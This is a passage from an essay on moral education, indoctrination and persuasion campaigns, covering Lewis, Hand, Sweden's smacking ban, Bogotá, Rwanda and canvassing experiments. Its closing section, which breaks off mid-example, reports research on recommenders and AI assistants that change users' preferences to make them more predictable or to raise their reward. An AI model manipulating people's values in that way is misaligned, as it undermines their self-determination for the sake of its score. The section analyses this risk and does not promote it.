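People had reason to give the occupying army the answers it wanted, so the true figures may have been worse. But about half of them said in the army's survey that Nazism had been a good idea, so they can't have been very afraid of the army.

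Denazification itself lost support. In the winter of 1945–46, about half of Germans in the zone were satisfied with how it was working, but by January 1949 only a sixth were. Two-thirds still thought it important to hold to account people who had furthered Nazism. They complained mostly that the process was harder on minor party members than on important ones, and that its judgments were inconsistent.

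In later surveys, committed antisemitism was less than half as common among Germans born in the 1940s, who went to school after the war, as among those born in the 1930s. American re-education may have contributed to this difference, but so may simply ending Nazi schooling, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

### Lewis on people who design other people's values

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Oxford scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagined planners with reliable methods for remaking people, unlike the clumsy ones these governments used. He argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. The owner of an aeroplane, for example, can refuse to carry you. It is also the power of earlier generations over later ones. If one generation learned to produce whatever values it liked, everyone born afterwards would have to live with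 its choices.

Lewis knew that adults have always shaped children, but he thought traditional teachers handed on a moral law that they believed bound them too. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country believed it himself. Lewis's planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would see values as natural facts to manufacture, and so would not be bound by the values they imposed. They could not ask whether it would be good to make people kind, because they would be deciding what counts as good. They would have only their own impulses to guide them. Lewis compared them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

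The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that, if there is no objective moral law, Lewis's argument against the Conditioners also applies to ordinary parents. A mother who teaches her son to share would be acting on her own preferences too. She couldn't avoid this by asking what he already values deep down, since a small child may not have settled values yet. Lewis could reply that there is a moral law, so parents who follow it are innocent. But Carlsmith points out that such a law doesn't become more likely to exist because living without it would be frightening.

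Carlsmith also distinguishes between creating someone who will have certain values and changing someone who already has different values and wants to keep them. Only the second is like breaking into a house and altering the sleeper's brain. The distinction helps in judging the boarding schools. A six-year-old who arrived at one was still partly unformed, but already had a language, a family and the beginnings of a faith, which the school set out to replace.

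The historical cases raise another difficulty for Lewis, because many of the people who did the damage held themselves to the values they taught. Missionaries believed that Christian morality bound them as well as their pupils, and the cellmates in Peking were earnestly reforming themselves. Lewis would say that ideologues exaggerate one part of traditional morality until it overrides the rest. That may be true, but it condemns them for what they taught rather than for exempting themselves from it.

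Part of Lewis's argument still holds. He thought a legitimate reformer starts from something people already accept and shows that a custom conflicts with it. Chinese campaigners against foot-binding did this, and the boarding schools did the opposite. We should also ask whether the people who impose a standard apply it to themselves. Canadian officials tolerated death rates in these schools that no other school system would have accepted.

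### When teaching a moral rule is indoctrination

Almost everyone agrees that children should learn some morals, so philosophers of education ask the narrower question of when teaching becomes indoctrination. John White defines indoctrination as teaching intended to prevent reflection on a belief. Michael Hand, in *Moral education and indoctrination* (2018), defines it by its result, that the learner holds the belief on some basis other than evidence and argument. Suppose a kindly missionary would welcome questions, but his pupils are so in awe of him that they never think of any. Hand would call this indoctrination, but White probably would not. The result seems the better test, because the pupils are equally unable to think about the matter whatever the missionary intended.

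Hand (2019), in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, starts from three claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that moral education aims to make children accept moral standards and believe they are justified. The second is that reasonable people disagree about morality. The third is that teaching something as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination. Together, these claims seem to imply that all moral education is indoctrination.

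Hand denies that the disagreement extends to everything. People are roughly equal in strength, care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, and compete for scarce goods, so without shared rules they would keep falling into conflict. This gives everyone a good reason to accept rules against killing, stealing and lying, and rules that require people to be fair, keep promises and help those in need. Teachers may teach these rules as justified. They should discourage unjustified standards and help children reach their own view on controversial ones.

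Hand considers a disagreement reasonable if the evidence and arguments allow more than one conclusion. In one of the occupation's surveys, 65 per cent of Germans in the American zone thought teachers should have the right to beat very unruly children. On Hand's view, whether disagreement about this is reasonable depends on how strong the case is on each side, not on how many people hold each view. The same applies when a parent asks an AI assistant about smacking.

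White objects that a pupil might understand why society needs a rule against theft and still steal sweets, since one theft will not bring society down. Hand replies that the argument is meant to show why it is worth becoming someone who doesn't steal, and that it is hard to keep pretending to be such a person. Besides, most people care at least a little about those they would harm. This is a fair answer for most pupils, though perhaps not for one who lies well and has little sympathy for others.

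The philosophers Matthew Clayton and David Stevens ask why, if the point of morality is peace, a teacher should not indoctrinate children into being peaceful. Hand answers that indoctrination damages a child's ability to think, so the rule against causing harm already forbids it. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* argues that the justification for the basic rules fails by its own standards and may lead teachers to indoctrinate without noticing. If so, teachers need a better justification, but they could still teach each rule with only as much confidence as the reasons for it support.

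Hand expects adults to train a small child's habits and feelings as well as explain, and they can give her good reasons when she is older. Nazi teachers had no such reasons to give. Hand also expects beliefs not based on evidence to resist evidence, and the Germans born in the 1930s fit this pattern. But people also hold on to well-founded moral beliefs, so persistence alone does not prove indoctrination.

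### Warning signs

The cases share several features that someone could have noticed at the time, without waiting to see how things turned out.

| | Boarding schools | Peking prison | Nazi schooling | Occupied Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from family and friends | Yes | Yes | No, most children lived at home | No |
| Control of information | Yes, within the school | Yes | Yes | Partly, through licensed newspapers |
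| No way out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, for people who needed certain jobs |
| Compulsory confession | Not the main method | Yes | No | Partly, through the questionnaire |
| No say for the people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, then less so |

The five signs are more useful for identifying wrongdoing than for predicting whether an attempt will work. The Peking prison showed all five signs and converted few Westerners, while Nazi schooling showed only three and its effects lasted for decades. Children are easier to influence than adults, and those in Nazi schools went on living among people who had learned the same things.

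Ordinary schools have some of the signs too. Attendance is compulsory in many countries, and pupils rarely choose the curriculum. But they usually go home to parents who may disagree with the teacher, and in a democracy those parents can vote for a different curriculum. Pupils can also read other books and later reject what they learned. A school that lost these safeguards would become more like the cases above, even if its lessons stayed the same.

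The American occupation of Germany began with a good deal of compulsion. Some of it could be justified without appealing to re-education. Mill's harm principle would allow removing a Nazi judge, for example, because it protects the people who come before him, whatever he believes. The occupation also left people more freedom than the other programmes did. Germans kept their families and churches, complained about denazification to the army's interviewers, and were voting in local elections by January 1946.

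The Americans also handed back power without waiting for a general change of heart. In February 1949, three months before the Federal Republic was founded, well over a third of Germans in the American zone said they would rather live under Nazism than Communism if they had to choose. Fear of the Soviet Union, which was then blockading Berlin, probably explains much of that answer.

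## Campaigns and lessons tested by results, 1979 to today

In March 1979, Sweden became the first country to ban parents from smacking their children, after parliament approved the ban by 259 votes to 6. The ban is part of family law and carries no penalty of its own, so a parent who gives a child a light smack breaks the law but commits no crime. Its supporters wanted to change parents' minds, and voters who disliked the attempt could vote for different politicians.

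Since 1979, several elected governments and charities have tried to teach morals with much weaker tools than those used in the Peking prison or the boarding schools. Researchers have measured the results, and some chose at random who would receive the teaching, which nobody could do for duelling or Prohibition.

### Sweden's ban on smacking

The ban followed several smaller steps. Teachers lost the right to hit pupils in 1958, and in 1966 parliament removed parents' right to smack from the family code. Many parents still believed they had it. In 1975 a court acquitted a man who had left bruises all over his three-year-old daughter, because it thought he had stayed within his right to punish her. Parliament wanted the ban to end this confusion, according to *Never Violence*, a report by Modig (2009) for the Swedish government and Save the Children.

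Under the new text, children "may not be subjected to corporal punishment or any other humiliating treatment", which also ruled out threats and ridicule. A parent who caused real injury or pain could still go to prison under the ordinary law of assault. But according to Leviner, in *The Swedish Prohibition against Corporal Punishment from a Comparative Perspective*, assault does not include slight, brief pain. The law therefore forbade a mild smack but did not punish it. Leviner describes this as deliberate, because parliament wanted to convince parents, not make criminals of them.

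The government sent every household with children a brochure called *Can You Bring Up Children Successfully without Smacking and Spanking?* It also printed information on milk cartons so that families would talk about the law. Clinics for pregnant women and small children advised parents on other ways of handling conflict. Two years later, more than 90 per cent of families knew that the law had changed.

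Most of the measured change in opinion came before the law and the brochure. Pollsters asked Swedes whether children need corporal punishment from time to time. Agreement fell from 53 per cent in 1965 to 35 per cent in 1971 and 26 per cent in 1978, and it was still 26 per cent in 1981, after the law and the brochure. These figures come from Larzelere (2004), *Sweden's smacking ban*, a critique published by two British groups opposed to a ban. But Roberts (2000), in *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment*, analysed all the available polls and had also concluded that the law did not speed up the decline. Even Modig accepts that attitudes towards corporal punishment were largely negative by 1979.

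It is harder to say what happened to opinion after 1981, because the survey question had changed by 1995 and the earlier and later results are not directly comparable. Durrant (2018), in *Findings of International Research on Law Reform*, reports that approval fell from 26 per cent in 1981 to 11 per cent in 1995 and 8 per cent in 2011. However, the 11 per cent were people who favoured mild physical punishment, and another 22 per cent opposed it in principle but said they could use it if they were upset enough. In the same survey, 34 per cent agreed at least partly that mild or moderate punishment is sometimes necessary. Larzelere treats this as an increase from 26 per cent, which is no more convincing, because it is easier to agree that a mild smack is sometimes necessary than that children need hitting from time to time.

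The law may have done more to change behaviour. In the 1960s a little over half of parents approved of smacking, but more than 90 per cent of preschool children were smacked, so many parents were doing something they thought was wrong. By Modig's figures, fewer than half of children were smacked in the 1970s, about a third in the 1980s, and only a few per cent after 2000. A parent who already disapproves of smacking needs something else to do when her son is screaming in a shop, rather than another argument against it, and the clinics could help with that. Leviner also gives much of the credit to parental leave, day care and the rest of the Swedish welfare state.

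Parents may be less willing to admit to smacking once it is illegal, but children's answers changed too. In 1994, 35 per cent said that a parent had ever hit them, and after 2000 the figure was below 15 per cent. Larzelere points to a survey from 1994–95 in which 32 per cent of teenagers born in or after 1979 said their fathers had physically punished them. Among people born between 1961 and 1977, the figure was 34 per cent, which suggests that the ban made hardly any difference. But 34 per cent looks low for people who were small when smacking was so common. Many had probably forgotten being smacked, which would hide a real fall.

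Critics also cite police records, in which assaults by relatives on children under seven rose from 99 in 1981 to 583 in 1994. Swedish officials say that people had become more willing to report abuse. Larzelere doubts that this explains the whole increase, because recorded assaults of the most serious kind rose even faster than the rest. Leviner supports the officials' explanation with surveys in which the share of children who had ever suffered serious abuse stayed at 3 to 4 per cent for decades, which is hard to reconcile with a sixfold rise in actual assaults. The steady share also means that the ban did little to reduce the worst violence.

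Progress has since stalled. *Violence is never okay!* (Thulin, Landberg and Jernbro, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 5,820 fifteen-year-olds. One in five had experienced physical violence from an adult, most often a parent, and 13 per cent thought violence in bringing up children could be acceptable in some circumstances. That share dropped sharply between 1995 and 2000 and has hardly moved since, though part of the drop may not be real because the 1995 figure comes from a different survey.

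Timing also makes it hard to judge the effect of bans in other countries. Germany gave children a right to a non-violent upbringing in 2000. For *25 Years of Non-Violent Parenting in the German Civil Code (BGB)*, Sitarski, Moritz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,530 people and found acceptance of corporal punishment lower than ever before. Even so, about a third of those who had raised children had at some point used corporal or emotional punishment. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, finds that the share of children whose teachers beat them is 12 percentage points lower in countries with bans, but warns that these countries may already have been moving away from corporal punishment. Governments tend to ban a practice after many voters have turned against it, so comparing countries with and without bans will usually make the bans look more effective than they are.

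Sweden's smacking ban may have been legitimate regardless of how well it worked. It satisfies Mill's harm principle because it protects small children, who cannot refuse a smacking. Parents who objected could still argue, vote and go to court. Some took their case to the European Commission of Human Rights, which dismissed it.

### Bogotá's citizenship culture

In 1993 Antanas Mockus, a mathematician and philosopher who was running Colombia's National University, dropped his trousers to quieten a hall of rowdy students. He resigned, stood for mayor of Bogotá as an independent, and took office in 1995. Harvard Gazette's *Academic turns city into a social experiment* quotes him describing the job as running "a 6.5 million person classroom". Several thousand people were killed in the city every year, and the traffic police were notorious for taking bribes.

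Mockus thought that law, conscience and custom regulate how people behave in public, each through both a fear and a satisfaction, as Riaño explains in *Addressing Urban Fear and Violence in Bogotá*. The law works through fear of punishment and the satisfaction of obeying it. Conscience works through guilt and the satisfaction of having acted well. Custom works through shame and the recognition people get from others. In a peaceful city, he thought, the three support one another, and things had gone wrong in Bogotá because they no longer did. For example, a driver might run a red light without feeling guilty or meeting other drivers' disapproval, even though the law forbade it.

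*Ethics and Citizenship Culture in Bogota's Urban Administration* (Nogueira de Oliveira, 2009) describes the same split in people's dealings with strangers. A resident who expected a stranger to cheat him might decide that his only choice was to cheat first. Such distrust works like a convention, because someone who is the only honest person loses out. More police would have made cheating riskier without changing what people expected of one another. Mockus therefore tried to change custom and called his programme *cultura ciudadana*, or citizenship culture.

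The best-known part of it was the mimes. The city began with 20, who followed pedestrians who crossed in the wrong place and imitated their every move. Another 400 later worked at junctions, mocking drivers who blocked the crossings. City hall also handed out 350,000 cards, some with a thumb pointing up and some with a thumb pointing down, so that people could show approval or disapproval without starting a fight. The reform societies of London had also relied on shame, but they took their victims to court and printed their names, whereas the mimes took no names and stopped teasing pedestrians once they reached the pavement.

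Other measures were voluntary. In 2002 the city invited residents to pay 10 per cent extra tax, and 63,000 people, households and firms did. That is equivalent to about one resident in a hundred, which is still surprisingly many for a voluntary tax. During a drought, Mockus appeared on television in the shower and turned off the tap while he soaped. Water use fell by 14 per cent in two months, and by more once the city added financial incentives. He also asked men to stay at home on three evenings so that women could have the streets. About 700,000 women and 200,000 men went out on the first evening, and some of the men called the mayor a clown. Riaño reports 40 per cent less violence than on an ordinary Friday, but this is weak evidence of a change in values because so many men were indoors and 1,500 policewomen were on duty.

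Accounts differ on how far killing fell in Bogotá. The Christian Science Monitor's *From colorful mayor to presidente?* gives a drop of 52 per cent, while the Harvard Gazette's figures imply more than 70 per cent. Both can be right, because the Monitor counts murders and the Gazette gives the murder rate. Murders fell from 3,340 in 1995 to 1,588 in 2004, and the rate fell from 80 per 100,000 people in 1993 to 22 in 2003. Bogotá was growing, so the rate fell faster than the count. If we assume the city had 6 million people in 1995 and 7 million in 2004, the Monitor's counts become rates of about 56 and 23 per 100,000, a fall of 59 per cent.

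The starting year accounts for most of the remaining difference. On these assumptions, the rate had already fallen from 80 to about 56 by the end of 1995, Mockus's first year in office. That drop is roughly two-fifths of the improvement people often credit to him, and some of it came before he became mayor.

Two critics, Pablo Casas Dupuy and Paola González, make this point and add that killings also fell, by 43 per cent in Medellín and 37 per cent in Cali, where Mockus was not in charge. They attribute the falls to the weakening of the drug cartels and other national changes. Riaño replies that killings fell more in Bogotá than in Colombia's other big cities, and that Bogotá kept its policies for longer.

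Besides using mimes, Mockus made bars close at 1 a.m., disbanded the 2,000-strong traffic police, and had thousands of other officers trained in mediation and basic rights. Residents set up more than 9,000 neighbourhood-watch groups with police help. Enrique Peñalosa, mayor between Mockus's two terms, rebuilt pavements and parks and opened a new bus system. Any of these could have reduced homicides. A campaign that offered gifts in exchange for guns collected 2,538 guns. According to the Gazette, homicides fell by 26 per cent although the city's disarmament drives removed less than 1 per cent of its firearms. Removing so few guns can hardly explain a fall of that size, though the publicity may have helped.

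The traffic figures are better evidence for citizenship culture, because they measure the behaviour the mimes mocked. The share of drivers and pedestrians who obeyed traffic signs rose from 26 per cent before the campaign to 75 per cent in 1996, though city hall produced these figures and had an interest in good news. Opinions may also have changed. Between 2001 and 2003, the share of residents who thought it better to own a gun for protection fell from 24.8 to 10.4 per cent, but people may have felt less need for a gun simply because the city had become safer.

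Later mayors gave more attention to poverty. In *Políticas públicas y símbolos*, Cadena Amaya and Viracachá Plazas (2019) traced the idea of citizenship culture through every city government up to 2016. Each government did something related to it, but its meaning changed considerably under the left-wing mayors.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

We cannot know what would have happened in Sweden without the brochure or in Bogotá without the mimes. Experiments address this problem by choosing at random who receives the message. Apart from chance differences, the two groups should then differ only in what they heard.

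During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, radio broadcasts urged people to kill their neighbours. Ten years later, a Dutch charity began broadcasting a soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), about two villages in conflict and the villagers who refuse to take part. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reported a year-long test of it in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). Several hundred people in about a dozen communities gathered each month to listen to recorded episodes of either *Musekeweya* or a soap opera about health, with each community's programme chosen at random.

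The drama changed listeners' sense of what people in their community should do, but did little to change what they personally believed about prejudice and violence. They were less likely to say that parents should tell their children to marry only within their own group, and more likely to say that someone who disagrees should speak up. At the end of the year, each group received a stereo and a set of cassettes to share. The health groups tended to leave the equipment with a local official, while the groups that had heard *Musekeweya* argued more and were more inclined to manage it together.

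As with duelling, changing what people expect of one another may matter more than changing their opinions. A programme may be able to change those expectations within a year even if nobody's opinion changes. However, Paluck's result is less secure than one might assume from the number of listeners, because the lottery assigned whole communities and there were few of them.

Changing perceived norms may also be dishonest. A drama that shows villagers as more tolerant than real ones are may help listeners behave better by giving them a false idea of their neighbours. The listeners in Rwanda at least knew they were hearing fiction and could discuss it afterwards.

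### Lessons on gender in Indian schools

In the north Indian state of Haryana, families have long preferred sons, and many adolescents think a woman's place is at home. The economists Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran tested a school programme there and reported the results in *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (2022). They studied 314 government schools and about 14,000 pupils. In roughly half of the schools, chosen at random, the charity Breakthrough ran regular 45-minute classroom discussions for more than two years. Boys and girls discussed topics such as who does the housework and whether girls should have jobs.

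Afterwards, pupils' attitudes were 0.18 standard deviations more favourable to equality. The researchers also describe this as converting 16 per cent of the attitudes that had been unfavourable. If one pupil who had the lessons and one who had not were picked at random, the first would hold the more egalitarian views about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the lessons had no effect. Pupils also reported behaving more equally, by 0.20 standard deviations, and both effects were still present two years after the programme ended.

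Most of this evidence comes from what pupils said about themselves, and they knew which answers their teachers would like. The researchers therefore measured each pupil's tendency to give approved answers and found little sign that it explained the result. They had no such check on what happens at home.

The effect lasted much better than that of the Sudanese films about genital cutting, perhaps because two years of discussion have more effect than a single screening. The programme also let pupils disagree with it, which a lecture would not have done.

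### Ten minutes on a doorstep

In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study in which a short conversation with a gay canvasser seemed to change people's views on same-sex marriage for months. The journal retracted it after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who wanted to build on the study, found signs that its data were invented. Broockman and Kalla then ran their own experiment.

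In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers in Miami talked to 501 voters for about ten minutes each. They talked about transgender people with some voters, chosen at random, and about recycling with the rest. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when someone had judged them for being different. These voters showed less prejudice than the recycling group, and the difference lasted at least three months.

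A larger study, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In its first experiment, on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging, prejudice and opposition to immigrants fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. This effect is small. If we randomly picked one voter who had the full conversation and one who had not, the first would be more favourable to immigrants about 52 per cent of the time.

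The canvassers had always listened and told stories in the same conversation, so their results could not show which one mattered. Many campaigners concluded, reasonably, that listening made the conversations work, since a person who feels heard may be less defensive. *Listen for a change?* (2025), by Broockman, Kalla and two colleagues, tested the two separately. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans. One lottery decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and another decided whether the canvasser listened carefully and without judgement.

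The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and it still had an effect five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more, but it did not make the story more persuasive. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, said in the Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening is clearly valuable between people but may do less to change minds than researchers had thought.

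The experiment covers only one topic, and a scheduled video call is not much like a stranger at the door. Still, it is the most direct test so far, and its results contradict the usual explanation of why canvassing works. Listening is still worthwhile because it lets the other person answer back. A story about one deserving immigrant can mislead, just as a few well-chosen studies can, and people are better able to notice this if they can reply with a story of their own.

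### Bans that strengthened what they attacked

Before the First World War, many American schools taught in German or offered it as a subject. In 1919, amid strong anti-German feeling, Ohio and Indiana banned it from elementary schools. In *Backlash* (2020), the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka followed the children of German immigrants into adulthood. She compared those young enough to experience the ban with older children in the same states, and with children of the same ages in neighbouring states without a ban.

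The ban on German in schools was meant to make German American children more American. As adults, those who had been at school under the ban were more likely to marry someone of German descent and to give their own children distinctly German names. The men were less likely to volunteer for the US forces in the Second World War. The Supreme Court struck down laws of this kind in 1923, so the ban lasted four years or less, but Fouka still found effects two decades later.

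One explanation is that parents made up at home for what the school had taken away. The pupils of the Indigenous boarding schools had no such protection. Another possible explanation is that Ohio and Indiana were more hostile to Germans in other ways, and children reacted to the hostility as a whole. Fouka's comparison with older children in the same states makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since insults may affect a nine-year-old more than a nineteen-year-old.

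In 2004 France banned conspicuous religious signs, including the Muslim headscarf, from state schools. Supporters hoped to keep religion out of the classroom and protect girls from pressure to cover their hair. Abdelgadir and Fouka studied the results in *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (2020), using surveys and interviews. Muslim girls who were at school when the ban began became less likely to finish secondary education, and the ban also affected their later work and family lives. They felt more discrimination and their religious identity grew stronger, but they also identified more with France, so the reaction was more complicated than the one in Ohio.

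The French evidence is also disputed. The economists Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete studied an earlier policy, a 1994 ministerial circular that encouraged schools to restrict headscarves, and concluded that Muslim girls' education improved afterwards. Both findings could be true, since they concern different policies ten years apart. Girls and their families may respond differently to a school that negotiates with them under a circular than to one that enforces a national law.

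### What lasting change and backlash have in common

The changes that lasted mostly began with people who already had doubts about the old practice. Swedish opinion had turned against smacking well before 1979, and many Swedish parents who smacked already thought it was wrong. Residents of Bogotá were tired of their city's traffic and violence. The 1912 ban on foot-binding also succeeded in many places after opinion had changed. Ohio's Germans, by contrast, saw nothing wrong with speaking German, and the state gave them no reason to think otherwise.

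Helping people adopt the new behaviour probably matters too. Swedish clinics taught parents ways to deal with a difficult child without hitting, and Bogotá's cards gave people a way to object without a fight. In France, a girl who wanted to keep wearing her headscarf had to take it off at the school gate or leave the school, and neither option addressed her reasons for wearing it.

Penalties seem to increase the risk of a backlash, but they are not enough to explain one. Prohibition had penalties and lost its support, while Nazi schooling was compulsory and shaped some of its pupils for life. Both measured backlashes came from bans that restricted a minority's language (German) or religious dress (headscarves) when many in the majority distrusted that minority. People in the minority may take such a ban as a sign that they do not belong. Sweden's ban on corporal punishment applied to every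 parent, although critics of Swedish social services say the services treat immigrants and the poor more harshly.

These patterns are plausible, but they rest on very few cases. Suppose we compare five cases in which change lasted with two in which it backfired. A feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each case has a 1 in 64 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Someone who checks twenty unrelated features has about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Several of the features here also occur together, so even if a pattern is real, we can't tell which of them mattered. The German and French bans, for example, were compulsory, aimed at children and directed at a minority.

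The cases also differ in what researchers measured. Canvassing studies ask people their opinions a few months later, whereas Fouka looked at marriages and names after twenty years. We don't know whether Paluck's listeners or the voters in Miami would show any difference after that long. Researchers also don't choose their cases at random, and are more likely to write about an unusual campaign, such as a mayor hiring mimes, than about a leaflet that everybody ignored.

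Published experiments have a similar bias. *Prejudice Reduction* (2021), by Paluck, Porat and two colleagues, reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice and found that 76 per cent tested brief or light interventions whose long-term effects were unclear. It also found signs that journals were publishing successes and leaving out failures. The most careful studies often found limited effects. An effect of 0.08 or 0.18 standard deviations is therefore a more realistic guide to what honest persuasion usually achieves than the large swings people remember from Bogotá.

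## Systems that learn what people want and change it

Changing the setting in which people choose often affects their behaviour more than trying to persuade them. For example, if an employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they opt out, more of them save, because people tend to stay with the default. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made such methods famous in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people in a predictable direction but forbids nothing and should be easy to avoid.

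Recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post for each user, also arrange people's options. But they learn from people's choices, which depend partly on what the software has already shown them. Such a system may change people's preferences while learning them, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

### Nudges and the publicity test

As a safeguard, Thaler and Sunstein adopted the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, which bars a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. One reason for the principle is that officials face embarrassment if a policy they hid comes to light. The more important reason is respect for the people they govern.

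The principle rules out some bad policies but allows others. It would have allowed Ohio's ban on teaching German, which legislators openly defended, and Prohibition, for which the Anti-Saloon League campaigned for years. A public defence also doesn't reach everyone. If a minister defends default pension settings for employees in parliament, many of those employees will never hear the speech.

Sunstein later gave stricter advice. *Cass Sunstein's Bill of Rights for Nudging* (The Mandarin, 2018) reports that he told Australian officials not to trick people by exploiting the brain's autopilot, and said genuine nudges leave people every chance to make an informed, deliberate choice. Defaults fit this advice awkwardly. An employee can opt out of the pension at any time, but the default works largely because few people stop to think about it.

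Critics often complain that nudges change what people do without teaching them anything. An employee enrolled in a pension by default saves more but has not learned why saving is sensible, and may stop after moving to a firm without that default. Swedish clinics, by contrast, taught parents other ways to handle a screaming child, which they could use anywhere. The lack of teaching matters little for pensions, because the money is there at retirement whether or not the saver understood the reasons, but it matters more for moral values, which people need in situations that nobody has arranged for them.

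Some nudges do inform people. Levine, in *Qualms about Behavioral Economics*, describes a British policy of telling people who are late with their taxes how many of their neighbours have already paid. If the figure is true, the reader learns something about a social norm and can still decide that the neighbours are wrong. *The Power to Nudge* discusses the political worry that far-reaching powers to nudge give a government "alien control" over its citizens. Users of a video site can't remove its engineers the way voters can replace a government.

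### Predictions that change people

While the designer of a pension default chooses a result (more saving), the designers of a recommender usually choose a score, such as clicks or viewing time, and let the software find whatever raises it. They may not know what the software has learned to do to people. This makes the publicity principle hard to apply, because nobody can publicly defend a policy without knowing what it is.

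A recommender can also improve its predictions by making its users more predictable (Ashton and Franklin, 2022, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*). When the predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether the software has learned about the users, the users have changed on their own, or the software has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

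A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a timely prediction that someone may develop a medical condition can help doctors prevent it (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the mathematics for machine learning. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. In their framework, the data depend on the model in use, so engineers who retrain a model on fresh data are fitting it to behaviour that the previous version helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if it already fits the data that result from its own use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

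Take a man whose feed mixes jazz with football, and who would give 30 per cent of his clicks to jazz if the feed had no effect on him. Suppose the platform estimates his jazz share as θ and fills that share of his feed with jazz. Suppose also that what he sees affects his taste, so that his actual share becomes

0.3 + 0.6θ.

The platform starts with an estimate of 0.3, which is correct. His share then rises to 0.48, the platform updates its estimate, his share rises to about 0.59, and the cycle repeats until both figures settle at 0.75. The estimate is now exactly right, so an engineer who checked its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the man clicks on jazz two and a half times as often as he otherwise would have.

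So far the platform has only been learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning from steering, in which a platform chooses predictions for the behaviour they will cause. Suppose the company rewards its software for guessing each click correctly. At the stable point, a guess of "jazz" is right 75 per cent of the time. If the software shows the man nothing but jazz, his share rises to 0.9, and the same guess becomes right that often. If it shows him only football, its best guess is right only 70 per cent of the time. The software is therefore most accurate if it turns him into a jazz fan. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term performative power for how much a platform can steer people in this way.

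In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann argues that when a predictive system changes people's values, the change is illegitimate because it undermines their self-determination, and that it will tend to make their values simpler. For example, an AI assistant might predict someone's requests more accurately by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for burger and fries.

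A researcher who commented on the essay replied that most recommenders don't work like this. They pick the item the user is most likely to click on now and do not plan further ahead. Clickbait gets the next click but may make the user harder to predict. If viewing habits grow more alike, this is usually a side effect, much as television changed people's habits without being designed to. Only a system that plans over many steps would steer users in a way that looks deliberate. Ammann accepted much of this and attributed part of the pressure towards predictability to the businesses that run the systems.

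The commenter is probably right about simple recommenders, but companies have been moving towards systems that plan. The evidence on how existing recommenders have affected people's opinions is also mixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that found echo chambers and others that did not, and notes that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

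### When a score replaces a value

Scores can change people's values even when no software is planning anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *Value Capture*, also known as value collapse. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, and these come to dominate that person's decisions. Nguyen's examples include step counts, likes on Twitter, citation rates and school grades. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen once grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly quit his profession, before he stopped chasing metrics and followed his curiosity.

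Such values come from outside the person, but so do most values, so their origin is not the whole problem. Institutions need measures that stay the same from year to year and office to office, so they favour whatever is easy to count and leave out what is subtle or still changing. A person who adopts such a measure as a value also adopts its omissions. Nguyen acknowledges the appeal of a ready-made value, which spares a person the painful work of deliberation.

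A mother who wants to be gentler with her son might install an app that counts the days since she last smacked him. Threats and ridicule, which the Swedish law also forbids, do not reset the count. If she comes to care about the count itself, she may reach day 40 with a frightened child and feel that she is doing well. Nguyen does not object to all such tools. The mother is still guided by her own richer value if she uses the count as a reminder, watches how her son is doing and drops the app when it misleads her.

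A company has the same problem when it sets a recommender to maximise viewing time. A better target, such as what users really want, raises a different problem because the system may be able to change what they want.

### Rewards that depend on changeable preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier and her present wishes. It might also find that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, and she might end up truly content.

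Engineers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a, which moves the world from its current state s to a new one. A fixed function R gives a reward for each move, and the system learns to maximise the expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ as well as s, and the reward function R_θ depends on θ. Two versions of the same person may therefore score the same event differently, so there is no single total to maximise until someone decides which version's scores count.

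In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. He gives these scores:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

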